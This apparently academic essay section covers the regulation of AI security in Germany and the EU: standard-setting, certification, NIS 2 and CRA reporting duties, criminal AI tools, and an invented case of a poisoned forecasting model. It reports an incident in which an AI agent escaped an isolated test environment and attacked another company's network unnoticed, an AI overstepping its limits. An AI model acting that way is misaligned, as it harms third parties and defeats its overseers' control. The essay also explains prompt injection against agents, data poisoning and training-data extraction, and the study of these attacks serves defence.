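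The structure of the process makes it reasonable to worry that industry dominates it, though Casarosa does not argue this. Anyone with an interest can in principle join a national committee, but members need technical knowledge and a great deal of working time, which a large software company can provide more easily than a consumer group or a start-up. DIN's slides invite companies to join and help shape the standards. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, call for stronger oversight that is independent and open to participation. At least two of them work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that would probably gain from more outside checks.

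Bitkom's paper is some evidence against outright industry capture of the standard-setting process. The association complains that the drafts are too detailed and too specifically European, which would be surprising if its members controlled the process. However, this only shows that companies have not got everything they wanted, since a standard can require tedious documentation and still be lenient about test results.

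Defenders of the system reply that legislators are not equipped to write technical tests. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a division of labour in which the law sets the aims of protection and standards implement them in line with the current state of the art. Kipker defends open terms in much the same way. A parliament that tried to define a test for manipulated loan applications would do it badly and would need years to correct it. That is a good reason for leaving the tests to somebody else, but it does not show that the present committees are the right people or that they will revise their work often enough.

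### What companies need from certification

Kutz and colleagues asked experts on AI applications what a certification process would have to offer. They held eight interviews with people from manufacturing, education, consultancies and associations. The sample is too small to show how common a view is, but large enough to reveal practical problems that a legal analysis easily misses.

The interviewees wanted metrics for deciding when a system handles a risk well enough to earn a certificate. They asked when a company may assess itself and when it needs an outside body, how long a certificate remains valid, and which changes to a system would invalidate it. Small companies should be able to afford the process, and a shortage of testing bodies should not hold up development. The required measures should not exceed the technical minimum, and everybody should accept some remaining uncertainty.

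Some of these wishes conflict. A precise metric makes planning easier, but the study also found that the importance of each risk depends mainly on how a system is used, and much less on the industry. One threshold for all credit-scoring systems might therefore suit a mortgage lender but be pointless for a shop that sells washing machines on instalments. A standard can address this by specifying the method (which attacks to simulate, how many attempts to make, how to report the results) and letting the provider justify the threshold. That would be a large improvement on Article 15, because an authority could at least compare two banks' results.

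Changes after certification are especially awkward for AI because the bank may retrain its model every month, and a certificate for the January version proves little about the June version. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented from the start. The exemption is sensible for small updates, but "substantial" is another indeterminate term that the standards must define.

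Kutz and colleagues mention private labels already offered by TÜV-IT and a subsidiary of the insurer Munich Re, and others planned by PwC and DEKRA. Issuers choose their own criteria, so a label can be useful evidence of care but carries no presumption of conformity.

Whether Kipker's approach works for AI depends on the finished standards. If the cybersecurity standard mainly requires policies, responsibilities and records, it will have the same strengths and weaknesses as ISO/IEC 27001. If it specifies which attacks to test, what to measure and how to set limits, it will supply detail that Article 15 lacks. One practical trial would be to give the same credit-scoring system to several testing bodies and compare their verdicts. Another would be to expose both approved and unapproved systems to attacks that the standard does not list. If the verdicts differed widely, or the approved systems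 failed as often as the others, the presumption of conformity would protect providers better than the people their systems assess.

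## Attacks on AI models and criminal use of generative AI

Kipker has said much more about people who misuse AI than about attacks on the models themselves. Slides that BSI presented in November 2025 list attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI as separate threats. In interviews, Kipker also raises a problem that involves no attacker: employees typing company secrets into a chatbot. Under the law, providers must make high-risk models hard to manipulate, offenders are criminally liable for what they do with AI, and employers must control how their staff use it.

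### How attacks on a model work

*Data poisoning* happens before or during training. A model learns patterns from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change what it learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, so ordinary tests will probably reveal it. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice. If an attacker alters 200 of 100,000 training records, the other 99.8% remain correct, and the model may pass every test while failing on the few inputs the attacker cares about.

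*Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model misjudge them. A credit-scoring model in effect draws a line between good and bad risks, and the loan broker in the earlier example found a small change that moved an application across it. Such an attack can work even if the training data are flawless.

An attacker can also extract confidential data from a model, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them when asked the right question. Even if a model does not reproduce a person's record verbatim, unusually confident answers about that person can suggest that the record was in the training data.

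AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks, have made extraction easier. Silicon Saxony's *Dresden Institute for Data Protection* (2026), a lawyer's summary of a BSI advisory, describes prompt injection, in which attackers give a language model harmful instructions directly or hide them in a website, document or email that it will read. An agent attacked this way may disclose confidential data or run the attacker's code, according to *Gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe hilft am besten eine KI-gestützte Abwehr* (Ladner, 2026), an article with an adviser from the security training company KnowBe4. The article recommends monitoring an agent's actions as well as its instructions.

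Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers all of these attacks, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Kipker appears to have published no analysis of them. He came closest at a Berlin security conference in June 2026. Euro Security's *Artificial intelligence exacerbates the risks posed by cybercrime* (2026) reports his warning there that new weaknesses arise when companies introduce AI under time pressure without planning protection from the start. BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, puts more of the blame on AI providers. In October 2026 she criticised the leading ones for being lax about cybersecurity, according to dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026).

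In *Wie steht es um die Cyber-Resilienz?* (2025), an interview with the magazine Compliance, Kipker called the digital supply chain the most pressing danger in IT security. He was referring to failures of cloud services, on which companies rely more heavily as AI spreads. The argument also applies to poisoning, although he did not make that connection, because a company that builds on somebody else's pre-trained model inherits any hidden weakness in it.

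### From WormGPT to autonomous attacks

In the interview with The Paypers, Kipker gave WormGPT as his example of criminal AI. It is a chatbot without ethical safeguards that produces phishing emails and malicious code. He mainly worried that such tools let even novices launch sophisticated attacks quickly and on a large scale. He contrasted WormGPT with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which he called ethical models that combat misuse.

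German criminal law already covers most of this conduct, whether or not the offender uses AI. The Criminal Code punishes fraud, unauthorised access to protected data, the alteration of data and computer sabotage. Section 202c also covers making or obtaining programs intended for committing certain computer offences. That could apply to a purpose-built criminal tool, but hardly to an ordinary chatbot that somebody misuses. Rudl (2026) explains in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, an article on a reform proposal by the German Informatics Society, that the same laws can get well-meaning researchers into trouble when they find and report security flaws.

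WormGPT looks modest compared with the AI agents described in BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). According to BSI, these agents now find vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them and combine several flaws into a single attack. Partly because of AI, the agency raised its rating of the IT security situation in Germany from "tense" to "tense to critical". Compared with the previous reporting period, scans for vulnerable systems rose by 57% and attacks that exploit such flaws rose by 48%, while new malware variants sent by email fell by 20%.

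These figures don't measure how much of the increase is due to AI, and BSI notes that attackers had for several years been moving towards exploiting flaws. Ladner, drawing on the same report, writes that attackers have so far used AI mainly to improve phishing and other forms of deception. Kipker's 2024 description therefore still fits much everyday crime, but it leaves out the most worrying new capability.

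In *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2026 guest column for his speakers' agency, Kipker (2026) discusses an AI system that broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's network. He names no companies, but the description matches an incident in which OpenAI models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

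Kipker argues that people had set the system's goal, access rights and surroundings badly, and that it pursued the goal by a route they had not expected. He rejects the idea that it had a will of its own. He was more concerned that it worked through several thousand steps and exploited unknown flaws without human help. Since no instruction can rule out every scenario, he wants strict technical safeguards, such as completely isolated networks.

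That is sound but incomplete, because Kipker also writes that the test environment was supposed to be isolated and that the system escaped through an undiscovered flaw. Isolation therefore also requires somebody who notices when it fails. Axios reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing. The incident also blurs Kipker's earlier contrast between criminal and ethical models, because the attacking system came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

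Kipker considers it unlikely for now that AI could cause a blackout through a cyberattack, because critical infrastructure is usually well secured and often separate from public networks. However, BSI found that many companies and authorities significantly overestimated their resilience, which is a reason for caution about his claim that infrastructure is well secured. He also says that China and Russia are developing AI without comparable safeguards, and cites attacks by the groups Volt Typhoon and Sandworm on foreign electricity and water networks. These attacks are evidence that states target infrastructure, but not that they used AI to do it.

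### Secrets typed into chatbots

In *Are Employees Thinking Before Sending Sensitive Company Data to LLMs?*, Kipker told Pandagle (2025) that he had often seen employees enter business secrets into language models without knowing that another user might later receive them. He finds users too trusting about what they type in and the answers they get. He said many companies use AI extensively but have no process for governing it. He wants them to train their staff and to write and enforce clear AI guidelines.

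A chatbot would normally reveal one user's secret to another only if its provider had trained a model on the conversation and the model had memorised the passage. Contracts for business customers often exclude such training. A more immediate problem is that the information is now on another company's servers, and the employer may not know what happens to it there. Kipker told The Paypers that without a policy, a company has no control over where data go or how others reuse them.

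The AI Act helps little here because the chatbot may be working as intended. If the text contains personal data, the GDPR applies. Germany's Trade Secrets Act protects business secrets only if their owner has taken appropriate steps to keep them secret. A company that lets staff paste design drawings into any chatbot they like therefore risks both exposing the drawings and losing legal protection for them. This is a stronger argument for an AI policy than Kipker's unsourced figure on how many German institutions lack one.

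A written ban is unlikely to be enough if the chatbot saves people an hour a day. An approved tool with suitable contract terms gives them less reason to use a private account.

### An invented example: a poisoned electricity forecast

Suppose a German electricity supplier with 120 employees buys power one day ahead, using a forecasting model that it trains on its own consumption records. It operates neither a grid nor a power station. On cold evenings the model predicts demand of 400 megawatt-hours, but customers use 460. The supplier buys the missing 60 at short notice for an extra 150 euros per megawatt-hour. This costs it 9,000 euros an evening, or 360,000 euros over 40 such evenings.

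Analysts discover that an outsider used a flaw in the purchased forecasting software to lower past consumption figures for cold days, and that the model was trained on the false figures.

The supplier's duties come from the BSI Act, which has implemented NIS 2 in Germany since December 2025. (Operators of grids and power plants have similar duties under the Energy Industry Act.) Section 32 requires the supplier to report "significant" incidents, for instance those that cause or could cause serious financial loss. The Act sets no threshold in euros. The Commission has set one for cloud providers and some other digital businesses, at 500,000 euros or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, but it does not apply to electricity suppliers. Since losses are still growing, the supplier would be wise to report.

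| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, under section 32 of the BSI Act | The joint reporting office of BSI and the federal civil protection agency | First warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, fuller report within 72 hours, final report one month after the fuller report |
| The software manufacturer, under Article 14 of the CRA | The responsible national computer emergency team and ENISA, through a single platform | First warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting the flaw, fuller report within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a remedy is available |
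| The supplier, under Article 33 of the GDPR, if the attack also affected personal data | The data protection authority | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to the people concerned is unlikely |

The supplier therefore has to send the first warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It has to state in the warning whether it suspects a malicious act, so it can't wait until it has proved who changed the data. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it has to add an initial assessment of how serious the incident is.

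The manufacturer's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before the CRA's main duties, and covers products already on the market. The manufacturer's 24-hour deadline starts only when it learns of the attack, so a supplier that keeps quiet also delays the warning to the software's other users. If the outsider had used a stolen password instead of a flaw in the product, the manufacturer would probably have nothing to report.

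Altering the records is an offence under section 303a of the Criminal Code, and it may also be computer sabotage if it seriously disrupted the supplier's data processing. The supplier has no general duty to call the police. Prosecutors usually need a formal request from the victim to pursue these offences, unless they see a special public interest in prosecuting.

Article 15(5) would probably not apply to this model even after December 2027. In the energy sector, Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that serve as safety components, and a forecast used for buying electricity is hardly a safety component. The example supports Kipker's wider view that the security of AI depends on much more than the AI Act, since the security requirements here come from NIS 2 and the CRA.

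It fits his criticism of NIS 2 less well. He told Compliance that the directive's list of security measures is more or less arbitrary and creates more uncertainty than clarity, and that he wanted rules more open to new technology. The list includes supply chain security and the secure purchase and development of IT systems, but it does not mention training data. The supplier might complete every item without checking whether its old consumption records were genuine. A more specific rule would have helped the supplier more than a more open one, unless a technical standard supplied the detail.

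### Should banks train their own models?

Kipker told The Paypers that financial institutions must create and train their own AI models on their own high-quality data rather than rely on external or general systems. The institutions could then understand and control how the models reach decisions, and avoid the bias that comes from poor web data.

A bank that collects its own training data can trace where a record came from and depends less on a supplier that might change or withdraw the model. It can also keep confidential data on its own computers, which reduces the risk of leaks.

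The argument is weakest on explainability, which depends more on the type of model than on who owns it. A neural network with millions of parameters is hard to interpret no matter who trained it, because nobody chooses the parameters by hand. A bank that buys a simple scoring formula can explain a rejection more easily than one that trains a complex network itself.

In-house data can also be poisoned. The electricity supplier trained its model on its own records, and a bank that trains a model on past applications will also train it on any forged ones. A model trained on customer data also gives attackers something new to extract. Kipker points out that a bank cannot simply reuse data it collected for a contract to train AI. The GDPR permits some reuse, such as for a compatible purpose, but the bank has to check whether its reuse is permitted before training begins.

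A bank that builds a high-risk system also takes on all of a provider's duties under Article 15. This may suit a large bank that already has a team for credit models, but a small savings bank might do better to buy a model and test it thoroughly. Euro Security's *Trust is good, understanding is better* points out that DORA's testing procedures, although designed for conventional IT, are equally suitable for AI. For chatbots, Kipker's advice is unrealistic if it means training a large language model from scratch, but a bank could run an existing open model on its own servers.

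### AI as a tool of defence

Kipker also wants companies to use AI against attackers. In *Tackling AI-Driven Cyber Risks*, the announcement of a conference talk, Kipker (2024) argues that relying on laws such as the AI Act is not enough and recommends AI tools for continuous monitoring. He explains in The Paypers that specialised models can detect unusual network activity, for example after a ransomware group has broken in, and automatically shut down the affected part of the network.

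The best argument for this is how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. Ladner reports that defenders had 25 days to close a newly discovered flaw in 2025/26, down from 53 a year earlier. In *Lagebericht zu IT-Sicherheit*, the news agency dpa gives an average of eight days before criminals exploit a new flaw. The two figures presumably measure different intervals, but a company that checks its logs once a month is too slow by either.

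Automatic shutdown is riskier than detection. Suppose an energy company's tool examines a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, the company receives about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. An analyst can sort through them with the help of further checks, but if the company disconnected equipment after every alarm, it would cause the disruption the attacker wanted. Automatic responses are better suited to steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a single user account.

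Silicon Saxony says that AI tools should supplement other measures, never replace them. The measures BSI recommends are mostly familiar: an inventory of systems, quick updates, restricted access rights and tested backups. Euro Security's *AI in Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly says that companies seldom lack AI and more often suffer from unclear system architecture and processes that nobody follows.

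### Can duties on companies restrain criminals?

Developers of criminal chatbots will not carry out conformity assessments. Ricardo Usbeck, a professor of AI, doubts that regulation can control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Leuphana's *Prof. Dr. Ricardo Usbeck on AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026), he says he expects attackers and defenders to end up with the same tools. Similarly, Kipker considers a global moratorium on AI development ethically desirable but unenforceable while China and the United States compete.

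Duties on companies can still make crime less profitable. In *Security means to reduce vulnerability* (Lüber, 2026), Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, says the real problem is the victims' own vulnerability, not an all-powerful enemy. If he is right, a company that installs updates promptly and keeps working backups leaves criminals less to gain, whichever AI tools they use. According to it-sa 365 (2026), the IT security professor Norbert Pohlmann expects powerful AI models to improve security in the long run, provided that someone responsibly closes the flaws they find.

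That condition is hard to meet, because an attacker needs only one open flaw, and BSI reports that resilience is improving only slowly. Kipker told Compliance that NIS 2 alone will not make companies secure across the board, but that it gives thousands of them a starting point. Small firms outside its scope do not have to meet its requirements, and criminals who choose the easiest target may move on to them.

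The other way to restrain offenders is to catch them, which is the state's task. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Mehr Cyberabwehr, mehr Eingriffe* that the German government approved a bill in May 2026 that would give the federal police forces and BSI wider powers against cyberattacks. Bitkom supported the aim but warned of far-reaching intrusions and risks for companies. In *Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung*, Grünewald (2026) proposes that the Federal Criminal Police Office should initially take provisional charge, because at the start of an attack it is often unclear whether the police or the military is responsible for responding. Autonomous agents could make this harder to determine. *KI und hybride Bedrohungen 2.0* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute DGAP, argues that they undermine existing ways of attributing attacks.
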